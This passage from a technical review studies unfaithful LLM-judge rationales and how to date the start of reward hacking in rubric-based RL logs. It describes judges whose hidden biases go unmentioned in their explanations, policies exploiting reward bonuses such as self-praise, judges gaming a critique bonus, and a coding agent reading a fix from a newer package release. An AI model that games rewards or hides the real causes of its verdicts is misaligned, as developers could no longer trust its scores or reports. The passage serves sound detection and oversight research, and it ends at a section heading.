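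A judge can also have many mismatched reasons and still train a policy without collapse. GPT-OSS-120B had a mismatch rate of 37.9% in the *R-Align* tests, close to Qwen3-14B's. As the strong judge in the Scale AI runs, it kept the exploitation rate low and stable, though it was grading single criteria there instead of comparing responses. Wang and colleagues' verdict-only judge found only about a fifth of the points humans made, but the policy it trained still rose from 41.1% to 62.0% in creative writing over 90 training steps, though a longer run might have ended differently.

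Part of the explanation may be that some mismatched reasons come from random guessing, and the policy can exploit only those that reflect a consistent bias, such as a preference for emojis. A developer should therefore look for poor reasons that recur across many records and check whether a worse response could satisfy them. A response can avoid the complaint "The character's name is misspelled" only by spelling the name correctly, but it could satisfy "B says it is under 100 characters" by making that claim falsely.

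### Training judges on human critiques

Wang and colleagues, another Alibaba team, found a similar problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* when they compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Gemini's accuracy on this dataset was 82%, so the simple guessing model above would attribute 22% of its correct verdicts to luck. The team found hardly any such cases in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right answer.

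The team also tested how well language models recognise a flawed critique, using 49 examples that people had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the critique directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those of a human critique. GPT-4o-mini went from 27%, worse than a coin toss, to 73%. The sample is small, but the gap matters for using a model to audit a training log. A policy's new responses come with no human critiques, so the auditor would have to judge directly, which is less reliable.

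Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human one. MetaRM is trained on the examples that have human critiques, and it scores the judge's critiques on the many that don't. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus for a good critique. The judge's writing changes during training, so the team kept updating MetaRM. Without updates, its accuracy gradually fell.

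Across seven tests, the critique bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. The effect on a policy trained with this judge was larger. Four leading models compared its responses with those of a policy trained with a verdict-only judge. They rated the first policy's responses better in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%, and the rest were mostly ties. The first policy's responses were also shorter, so a preference for length doesn't explain the result.

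The judges learned to exploit the bonus. When it depended on recall, the share of human points found, they wrote more and more critiques, which raised the chance of matching one. The team switched to F1, which also penalises critiques that match nothing. Late in training, identical critiques began to appear, so the team instructed the scoring model to check for repetition. Average precision, the measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, may also reward writing more, because extra reasons at the end of a list can raise the score but never lower it. Wang and colleagues did not limit the number of reasons during training, and they don't report whether the lists grew.

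A developer may be able to monitor a log easily by counting the adjectives and verbs in its stored rationales, without any human critiques. The critiques of the judge trained with the bonus contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. The judge trained with the bonus more often used words such as "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated", while the verdict-only judge relied on "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". A narrow vocabulary would only be a reason to read the rationales more closely, since the judge will also write "clear" more often if the policy writes clear answers.

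### Planting an error whose location is known

A researcher who plants an error in a response already knows what a sound rationale should mention. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors instead of human-written lists. Its dataset contains 2,092 questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other fields, each with a correct answer and a flawed one. GPT-4o put one error in each flawed answer: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstatement or a missing condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked whether rationales behind correct verdicts identified that error. A general statement that the other answer was more accurate did not count.

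Of 700 rationales from seven judges, 622 (89%) passed, a far higher rate than the HelpSteer3 figures would suggest. The judges and questions were different, but so was the standard. Here a rationale only has to name the single known error that separates the answers, whereas a judge in the Qwen study had to find several points that experts happened to write down. Some of the low scores for rationale consistency probably reflect that harder standard rather than unsound reasoning.

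On 245 harder pairs, chosen because at least one judge had got them wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%. The 95% intervals are 11–78% and 50–100% respectively, which suggests that each percentage is based on fewer than ten rationales. The difference could be due to chance, and Li and colleagues treat this measure as exploratory.

One human annotator agreed with Claude's decisions on 110 of 120 rationales, but could see Claude's answers while working. In all ten disagreements, Claude had rejected a rationale that the annotator accepted, most often one about a missing condition. If that pattern holds generally, the true pass rate is a little above 89%.

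The same method would work for a rubric judge. In the headache example, a developer could take a response that states the maximum dose, delete the figure and have the judge grade it again. If the judge still gives credit, its rationale will show what it accepted in place of the dose. If it denies credit but cites the tone, the verdict is right for the wrong reason. This works only for faults the developer thinks to plant, so it can't replace reading the log for unexpected ones.

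*Judging the Justification* (2026) also uses no reference explanations. Its method checks whether a rationale is valid and supports the verdict, then trains the judge to prefer the stronger of two rationales that lead to the same correct verdict. The paper reports better judgments and rationales for two families of models.

### A sound reason may not be the real one

None of these methods shows how a judge decided, because they examine only what it wrote. In the advertisement example, o3 gave sound reasons, but it might have preferred B for its layout and found the other faults afterwards. o3-mini gave poor reasons, but they may accurately describe why it chose B. For a developer looking for reward errors, a poor but faithful reason can be more useful than a good but unfaithful one, because the faithful reason identifies a feature the policy could exploit.

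When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons, it learned to write those reasons first and then give verdicts that contradicted them. Adding the verdict to the reward removed the incentive for open contradiction, but it did not ensure that the listed reasons produced the verdict. A judge can still earn the full reward by deciding on one basis and writing the reasons an expert would have given. To detect this, a researcher has to change one feature of a response and check whether the verdict changes without the explanation mentioning that feature.

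## Influences that judges leave out of their explanations

The most direct test for a hidden influence is to change only a detail that should make no difference. If the verdict changes, a faithful rationale should mention that detail.

### Swapping two labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions answered in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Below each pair they added an invented label for each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for one and a matching sentence dating the other to 1950. The judge chose the better response and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again about the same pair.

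*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Both papers measure the verdict shift rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label (the "cue").

The published shift rates don't quite match that definition. They give the difference in how often the judge chose the first response under the two labellings. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label, so its shift rate is

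$$0.72 - 0.42 = 0.30.$$

Flips toward the older label cancel flips toward the newer one in this subtraction, so the two figures are compatible with anything from 30% to 86% of the verdicts flipping. The net shift $s$ still gives the favoured label's win rate, which is $(1+s)/2$. With GPT-4o, the response labelled as new won 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that ignored dates. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 30-point net shift is between 9 and 17 points, depending on how many flips cancelled out, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

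### Large shifts and silent rationales

In the 2025 study, no rationale in any condition mentioned a label. The 2026 study found more variety. A negative shift for ethnicity means the judge favoured the response labelled as written by a white author.

| Judge | Label | Task | Net verdict shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30% | 0% |
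| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Creative writing | 29% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative writing | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Creative writing | 74% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Gender | Factual answers | 2% | 0% |

Each condition had 100 pairs, and the acknowledgment rate averages over both label orders, so each rate of zero is based on 200 rationales. By the $3/f$ rule, GPT-4o's true acknowledgment rate for dates is very probably below 1.5%. GPT-4o's shifts for dates are identical in the two papers (30% for factual answers and 16% for stories), so they are better treated as one finding than as two independent ones.

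What judges mentioned in their rationales often differed from what influenced their verdicts. GPT-4o's rationales mentioned neither gender nor dates, although dates affected its verdicts a great deal and gender barely did. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in almost half its rationales for factual answers, but ethnicity had almost no net effect on its choices. It mentioned dates in 57% of its rationales for factual answers but only 5% of those for stories, although dates shifted its choices by about the same amount in both. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will disclose influences as often on one task as on another.

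Averaged over all labels and judges, shifts were larger for creative writing (23%) than for factual answers (18%), and acknowledgment was lower (2% compared with 10%). This is unfortunate because developers depend on judges to grade creative writing, which has no known correct answer.

A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since scientific advice from 1950 may be out of date, and the instructions did not tell the judges to ignore the labels. A judge that openly gave less weight to an old answer might therefore be behaving reasonably. But the rationales would still be unfaithful for leaving the date out, and the justification for considering it is much weaker for short stories.

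### What a search of the log would return

Suppose a policy starts opening its answers with "Updated for 2025", and its reward rises. The developer suspects that the judge favours recent material and searches the stored rationales for "recent", "up to date" and "2025". If the judge reacts to the phrase as GPT-4o reacted to the labels, the search will return nothing, because the rationales will cite qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, as they did in the experiments. A developer who concludes from this that the judge is unbiased will leave the bias in place.

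The bias could be large enough to dominate training. If a win earned a reward of 1 and a loss 0, and half the responses in each group contained the favoured date, a 65% win rate would give those responses an average advantage of about +0.3 under the group-normalised formula, and the others about −0.3. Training would steadily favour the date without any mention of it in the log.

Searching the rationales can also raise false alarms. A search of Qwen3-235B's rationales would find many mentions of ethnicity, and a developer might spend days removing an influence that hardly affected the scores. Factors that the rationales mention are worth testing, but neither a mention nor the lack of one proves whether a factor influenced the scores.

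### The verdict came first

Both papers used verdict-first grading, with judges asked to return a JSON object that lists "selected_response" before "reason". The 2026 paper sometimes calls the explanation a chain of thought, but that term normally means reasoning written before the answer. These results are therefore strong evidence about justifications written after a verdict, but weaker evidence about rationale-first grading.

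The instructions also asked for a brief explanation, which leaves little room for minor influences. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of denied requests, cites research showing that language models, like people, name only some of the causes of a decision. That could justify leaving out a small effect, but it hardly justifies Claude 3 Haiku's omission of the date label, which decided most of its story comparisons.

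There are two other reasons for caution. All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026. The labels describing the responses also appeared in the judge's instructions, where a policy can't put them. A policy can write a date or claim expertise in its response, but a judge may treat that information differently there.

### Evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether changing the order of grading helps. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, they compared two summaries that a language model had paraphrased to have the same content, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed each summary to either a language model or an older extraction program. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge.

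In one test, a judge gave a verdict on summaries with swapped labels, then received the true labels. The summaries stayed the same, so a judge that relied only on their content would have had no reason to change its verdict.

| Grading procedure | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
|---|---|
| Verdict, then a short explanation | 76–85% |
| The same, with instructions to consider four criteria | 76–82% |
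| Quoted notes on each criterion, then scores, then a verdict | 5–22% |

Tapwal and colleagues describe the criterion-guided procedure as reasoning before deciding, but its printed template puts the verdict before the explanation. Naming the criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) did almost nothing to stop the changes. In the evidence-first procedure, the judge had to quote the text that supported each note, could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone.

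Some of the improvement is built into that procedure, because a judge that can't change its notes has little room to change its verdict. The judge also saw the labels while writing the notes, so a label could have influenced which passages it quoted. Ties alone can't account for the difference. Without labels, the evidence-first judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, but the criterion-guided judges did so in 71% to 84% and changed their verdicts far more often.

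The researchers also altered the summaries themselves, which is closer to what a policy can do. They padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Criterion-guided verdicts shifted most toward the altered summary, by 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for direct verdicts and at most 2 for evidence-first ones. A list of criteria can evidently make judges more susceptible to these changes if they mistake padding for completeness and confidence for accuracy.

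In these tests, between 48% and 70% of the criterion-guided judges' explanations reflected the feature indirectly, using language that matched the padding or confident tone. For instance, some treated length as "detail". A developer who searches a log for "long" would miss these explanations. Searching for "detailed" would find them, but would also return explanations for responses that really are detailed.

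The paper also reports that explanations changed greatly after labels appeared, even when the verdict did not. The average distance between the two explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances are hard to believe, because unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on that scale, and the same paper reports distances of only 0.08 to 0.28 in the padding and confidence tests. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The gap between 5–22% and 76–85% is wide enough that their absence matters little, but the gap comes from small judges and a single task.

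### Newer judges that explain before deciding

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges had to write a short explanation before the verdict and to ignore the order, length and names of the two answers. The researchers sent each original prompt twice to count the verdicts that changed by chance, then subtracted them. The label studies did not make this correction.

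Labels had little effect on these judges. Claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed between 1 and 6 verdicts in every 100, as did attributing that answer to a famous model. Notes about an assistant's identity changed at most 2. The instructions may partly explain these low numbers, since GPT-4o, given the same prompt, changed only 3 verdicts for the claimed majority and 6 for the names. Lukassen and colleagues did not test dates or education, the labels that produced the largest shifts in the earlier work.

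Features of the answer itself remained powerful. The table gives the median share of verdicts for the better answer across the five judges.

| Change to the better answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 97% | 30% |
| Invented citation | 67% | 31% |
| Padding | 97% | 85% |

The judges usually penalised these features. Some of the penalties may be deserved, because the citations were false and rewriting an answer to sound angry or fearful can make it less clear. But if a judge also marks down real citations, which the study didn't test, a policy trained on its scores would learn to stop citing sources.

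The study did not count how often the explanations mentioned these features, so it can't show whether writing the explanation first makes a judge more likely to disclose them. In one printed explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes the claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, says that popularity does not measure accuracy, and chooses the better answer. A simple search would count this as an acknowledgment, although the judge explicitly rejected the cue.

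Two of the five judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also reason in hidden text before writing their explanations, so they may have already made the decision by then.

### Reasoning models that leave out a cause

Tests of models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions give more direct evidence about reasoning before a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models reason and then answer yes or no, which is similar in form to marking a criterion as met or not met. They edited one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that changed the decisions but that the models did not give as a reason.

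Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, describing the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the stated grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Someone who saw only one of the applications would have read an ordinary financial argument. Over 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Although the model reasoned before deciding, it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

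This effect is much smaller than the shifts for date labels, and the models often cited other attributes in their explanations. When a model had no hidden bias on an attribute that appeared in the results, 83% of the time this was because the model had cited it. Small effects are also hard to detect. A test with 100 pairs would usually miss a bias of 3.7 points, because at least six verdicts would have to flip, all in the same direction, to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

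Whether a model's reasoning records an influence also depends on how the influence reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open reasoning models information about a user's preferences, then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention, because a model can mention a preference without saying that it will act on it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it.

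A judge must likewise infer a response's tone or padding, because the response doesn't state them. Judges in a real training log may therefore acknowledge such influences even less often than the label experiments suggest, though Gema and colleagues studied answers rather than grading. They also found that telling the models their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably make it more complete.

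Models differ widely in how faithfully they report what influenced them, so a developer has to test the particular judge in use. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that open reasoning models differed by up to 50 percentage points in how faithfully they reported using hints. It also cites evidence that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. If so, counting mentions overstates how much models leave out, because a text classifier can miss an influence that the model expresses indirectly.

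If the judge reasons before writing its visible explanation, that reasoning is worth storing separately. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted sentences into their reasoning. Without an insertion, the expected item, such as Einstein, appeared more than 99% of the time. When the inserted sentence told the model to avoid that item, it appeared 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason given.

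The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. The models disclosed the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of their answers when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. The rest of the answers gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to include several fields of science. In those cases, a log that kept only the later explanation would have lost the real cause, which was in the models' reasoning.

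### What an unfaithful rationale can still reveal

A reader can check a rationale's claims about the criterion, the response and the score without knowing what caused the verdict. In the headache example, a reader can catch an invented dose, or a warning accepted in place of a dose. Either way the credit is wrong, even if the judge actually gave it because of the response's confident tone. Mahmoud and colleagues' classification of 53,447 wrong credits by what the judges accepted is useful for the same reason, even if some of the rationales are after-the-fact justifications.

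Contradictions between a rationale and its score are even easier to find. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) measured a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers in models under adversarial pressure to change their answers. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning had still reached the correct one in 50% to 55% of cases on three sets of questions. A separate run of Qwen3-32B identified these cases by reading the reasoning and reporting which answer it supported, without seeing the question or the correct answer.

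The same procedure would work on a reward log. A second model could read each rationale without the verdict and report whether it supports "met" or "not met". A person would then review any mismatch with the stored verdict. For example, the judge may write that the response gives no maximum dose and then mark the criterion as met. The rationale would identify a score that needs correction, though it would not explain why the judge gave credit. This check will find fewer errors in verdict-first grading, because the judge writes the rationale after the verdict and will tend to make it agree.

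A repair can also work when the judge's stated reason is not the real one. Suppose that in the headache example, the judge gave credit because of the confident tone but cited the warning about the recommended dose. The developer rewords the criterion to require a figure in grams and has the judge grade the stored responses again. If the judge now refuses credit, that reward error is gone, whatever caused it. If the judge still gives credit and cites a figure, a quotation check will show that the figure is not in the response.

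But the judge's preference for a confident tone would remain, and it could affect other criteria that are worded more loosely. If the judge keeps giving credit wrongly and states different reasons each time, the developer should suspect a shared cause that the rationales omit, and test for it by editing the responses.

A convincing rationale can also make a wrong verdict look right. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites a 2024 study in which readers relied too heavily on wrong explanations. A reviewer can reduce this risk by deciding whether the response meets the criterion before reading the judge's rationale. This takes longer per record, but the reviewer's verdict then doesn't depend on the rationale.

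## Dating the start of reward hacking from logs that contain no rationales

Because rationales may leave out the real cause of a score, developers need to know how much they can learn from the rest of the log. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six training runs in which a policy had exploited a biased reward. Several detectors estimated the step at which the exploitation began, using logs that contained no rationales from the judge. A developer needs this estimate to choose a checkpoint to return to. If it is too late, the policy will still have learned some of the exploit, and if it is too early, useful training is lost.

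In an ordinary training run, nobody knows when reward hacking began, so estimates of its start can't be checked. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with a known fault in its reward.

### A bias paid as a bonus

CHERRL has two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B. One grades each response against its rubric and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other checks only whether the response has one particular feature, such as praise of itself, and returns a bonus of 1 or 0. The reward is

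$$r = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}.$$

A response that earns 0.6 under the rubric and praises itself gets 1.1, more than a perfect response without the praise.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on HealthBench or on VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with checkable constraints. In separate runs, the bonus rewarded particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, or a three-part format. In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The policy never exploited the bonus for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench.

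The self-praise bonus did the most damage. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on the HealthBench test before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score alone, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

To check the clean judge, two authors graded responses from 24 randomly chosen steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Setting the reference start step

Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step at which two signals are both high. The reward gap $G(t)$ is the average reward at step $t$ minus the average clean score. For a single response this difference is either 0.5 or 0, so $G(t)$ is half the share of responses that earn the bonus. The shortcut prevalence $M(t)$ is the percentage of high-scoring responses (those with a reward of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern for the shortcut, such as the phrase "feel free". After averaging each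 signal over five neighbouring steps, the start is

$$t_{\text{start}} = \min\{t : \tilde G(t) \ge \Delta \ \text{ and } \ \tilde M(t) \ge m\}.$$

Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried twelve pairs. They combined three values of $\Delta$ (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, at which 16%, 20% and 24% of responses earn the bonus) with four values of $m$ (15, 20, 25 and 30). They used the most common of the twelve resulting dates as the reference start step, and the range from the earliest to the latest as the reference interval.

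| Dataset | Bonus for | Reference start | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The clean score cancels out of the reward gap, so these dates mark when the policy started using the shortcut, which may not be when its responses started getting worse.

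Five of the authors also labelled 120 responses from four of the runs without seeing the training step or the reward. On average, two annotators gave the same label 85% of the time. People can evidently recognise these shortcuts consistently, although all five annotators had worked on the project. Agreement about single responses also doesn't confirm when reward hacking began.

Each date comes from one run, and a repeat could give a different date. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that runs with identical settings began hacking at different steps. When the median start of five runs was used to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. (A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model was off by 11.3%.) Given the 23.5% error, the difference between steps 91 and 116 could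 easily be chance, but the difference between 116 and 460 is much too large to be. *SimHack* counts hacking as having started when half of all responses do it, which is a later point than CHERRL's, so dates from the two projects aren't comparable.

### Why a policy finds some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the spread from 68 to 478 by how often the rewarded feature appears in good responses. Let $p_s$ be the share of successful responses that have the feature and $p_f$ the share of unsuccessful ones, where success means a clean score above 0.5. The odds ratio is

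$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_f/(1-p_f)},$$

calculated over the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups. If 10% of unsuccessful responses praise themselves, a ratio of 0.57 means that only about 6% of successful ones do.

When a feature appears mostly in poor responses, their low clean scores offset part of the bonus. Those responses get smaller advantages, so the policy takes longer to learn to produce the feature. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest starts. Tone and particular words had ratios near 1, and the policy exploited them within the first 116 steps.

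The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the start step is −0.83. With only six runs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. The ratio also depends on the period chosen. For format, it is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. On HealthBench, hacking with particular words also started earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

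The odds ratio also doesn't reflect how rare a feature is. A feature that appears in one response in 10,000 can have a ratio of 1, but the policy will seldom produce it and earn the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two runs without hacking.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the untrained policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and called the product exposure. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems using judges with faults of their own, such as accepting a lone "{" as a correct answer. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation also tended to start earlier when exposure was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

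The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few responses earned credit, so each response credited by mistake received a larger advantage.

In CHERRL, a shortcut usually spread fast once it started. The exception was the three-part format, whose slow spread accounts for the 142-step reference interval. It probably spread slowly because it is hard for a small policy to produce. Even when told to use the format, Qwen3-4B did so in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

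### How the detection agent searches a log

The researchers' own detector is an agent, a language model that can call tools to read files and run code. For each response, it is given the training step, the prompt, the response, the score and the rubric. The score is the rescaled total reward and doesn't show how much of it is bonus. The agent analyzes the complete log after training has ended, so the results measure how well it dates the start of reward hacking, not whether it could give an early warning during training.

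In one successful search of the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the agent worked as follows.

1. It read responses from early, middle and late checkpoints to see what had changed.
2. It noticed that later responses tended to close by telling the user to "feel free" to ask more, and recorded this as a hypothesis.
3. It ran code to measure how common the phrase was at a series of steps.
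4. It found the stretch in which the phrase became common and examined the steps there closely.
5. It reported step 91 with its evidence: the phrase was rare or absent beforehand, rose sharply, and stayed common afterwards.

Step 91 is also the reference start. In a VerInstruct run, the agent used the same method to find that the policy was overusing "empower" and related words. OpenAI has traced a real habit of this kind by auditing individual words. No single word identifies self-praise, so the agent relied more on reading high-scoring responses and chose step 480 as the start, compared with the reference of 478.

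The search can fail even when the agent recognises the shortcut. With an older model, Qwen3-235B, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the "empower" run and reported that hacking started at step 631, the end of training. The reference start was step 116. A developer who went back to a checkpoint just before step 631 would keep a model trained through about 500 steps of hacking. Limiting the number of tool calls often led to similarly late estimates. Wang and colleagues advise human auditors to measure a suspected shortcut at widely spaced checkpoints first, then read closely where it rises.

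### Results over six runs

The comparison included Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running with four different models. It received the same files and could write its own analysis scripts, but it lacked the detection agent's special tools. The comparison also included two fixed monitors that examined evenly spaced steps one at a time, one of them without access to the scores.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Total distance outside the intervals | Runs missed |
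|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The monitor that also received the scores missed three runs too.

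The best agent was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of its error, 82 steps, came from the VerInstruct format run, where its estimate of step 383 was still well inside the reference interval. Its errors on the other five runs totaled 38 steps.

Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus is the fairest comparison because it used the same model as the best detection agent. Its total error was 78 steps higher, but the whole difference came from one run, in which it dated the "empower" habit 104 steps late and the detection agent dated it 16 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code's total error was lower, at 94 steps against 104, although the detection agent deviated less from the reference intervals. The evidence that the special tools help is therefore weaker than it appears from the totals.

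The largest errors seem to come from dating the wrong change. With Haiku, Claude Code dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to step 158 instead of 460 and attributed the hacking to longer responses. With Opus, it dated the format shortcut 180 steps too early after detecting a general increase in formatting.

An agent can date the start of a bias accurately and still describe the bias poorly. The best agent described the "feel free" habit as "length inflation", though it cited the phrase as evidence. The Qwen3.5-397B version was only one step off on HealthBench self-praise, but described it as a format template. Claude Code with Sonnet dated the biases less accurately, but its descriptions were close to the real bias in all six runs. Wang and colleagues scored only the dates. The description matters at least as much as the date to a developer who has to repair the reward, because returning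 to an earlier checkpoint without fixing the fault would let the policy learn the same habit again.

Where the researchers ran a detector several times, the published date is an average, so early and late errors can cancel out. In repeated trials on four of the runs, Claude Code with Opus was slightly more consistent than the best detection agent. The detection agent costs about $0.05 per run, compared with $0.46 to $1.56 for Claude Code with Anthropic's models, so a developer could easily run it several times and see how much the dates vary.

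The appendices give no false-alarm rate. They show training curves for the two runs without hacking, but no detector results for them. All the runs in the table contained hacking, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have missed none of them. Even with detector results, two runs without hacking would be too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. A detector with a 75% false-alarm rate would still have about a 6% chance of raising no alarm on either run.

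### Comparing responses over time

The fixed monitors used the same model as the best agent, but judged three responses from each of 16 steps without comparing steps. The monitor without scores missed all three HealthBench runs. In one of them, the shortcut was ending answers with "Feel free to ask". This is an ordinary way to end a medical answer, so no single response is suspicious, but the rise in prevalence from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111 is.

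The monitors also had no tools and saw only 48 responses per run, so the lack of comparison may not be the only reason they failed. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested comparison more directly, using 517 synthetic records of coding agents at work, 249 of them free of reward hacking. GPT-5.2 scored a macro-F1 of 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it saw several together. Detection improved when more of the records in a group were harmless. Including responses from early checkpoints could help for the same reason, since almost every response late in a hacked run may contain the shortcut.

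A suspected change needs testing before anyone acts on it. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model they had trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. They had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses. They also ran the logged text through a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features, which often match recognisable concepts. They then grouped related features whose strength changed as training progressed.

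To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed a language model one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which, both with and without giving it the hypothesis. Of the 29 hypotheses from grouped features, 26 made the model's answers significantly more accurate. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries did, although three developers of the game environment had rated the summary hypotheses slightly more helpful. A detection agent could run the same test on its own hypotheses.

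This test shows only that behaviour has changed, and real learning changes it too. Telling learning from hacking requires judging whether the change makes responses better, and a false-alarm test would measure how reliable that judgement is.

The judgement is easier for coding agents' logs than for essays that praise themselves, because the logs often contain direct evidence of cheating, such as the commands used. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the developers regularly audited their agent's logs throughout training. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a bug in a software package, but it installed a newer release and read the fix there. The developers used such findings to close loopholes, and a separate grader set the reward to zero for confirmed cases. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%, not counting any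 the auditors missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives monitors the harder task of identifying the exact commands in a long log that make up a hack.

### Why CHERRL can't test rationales

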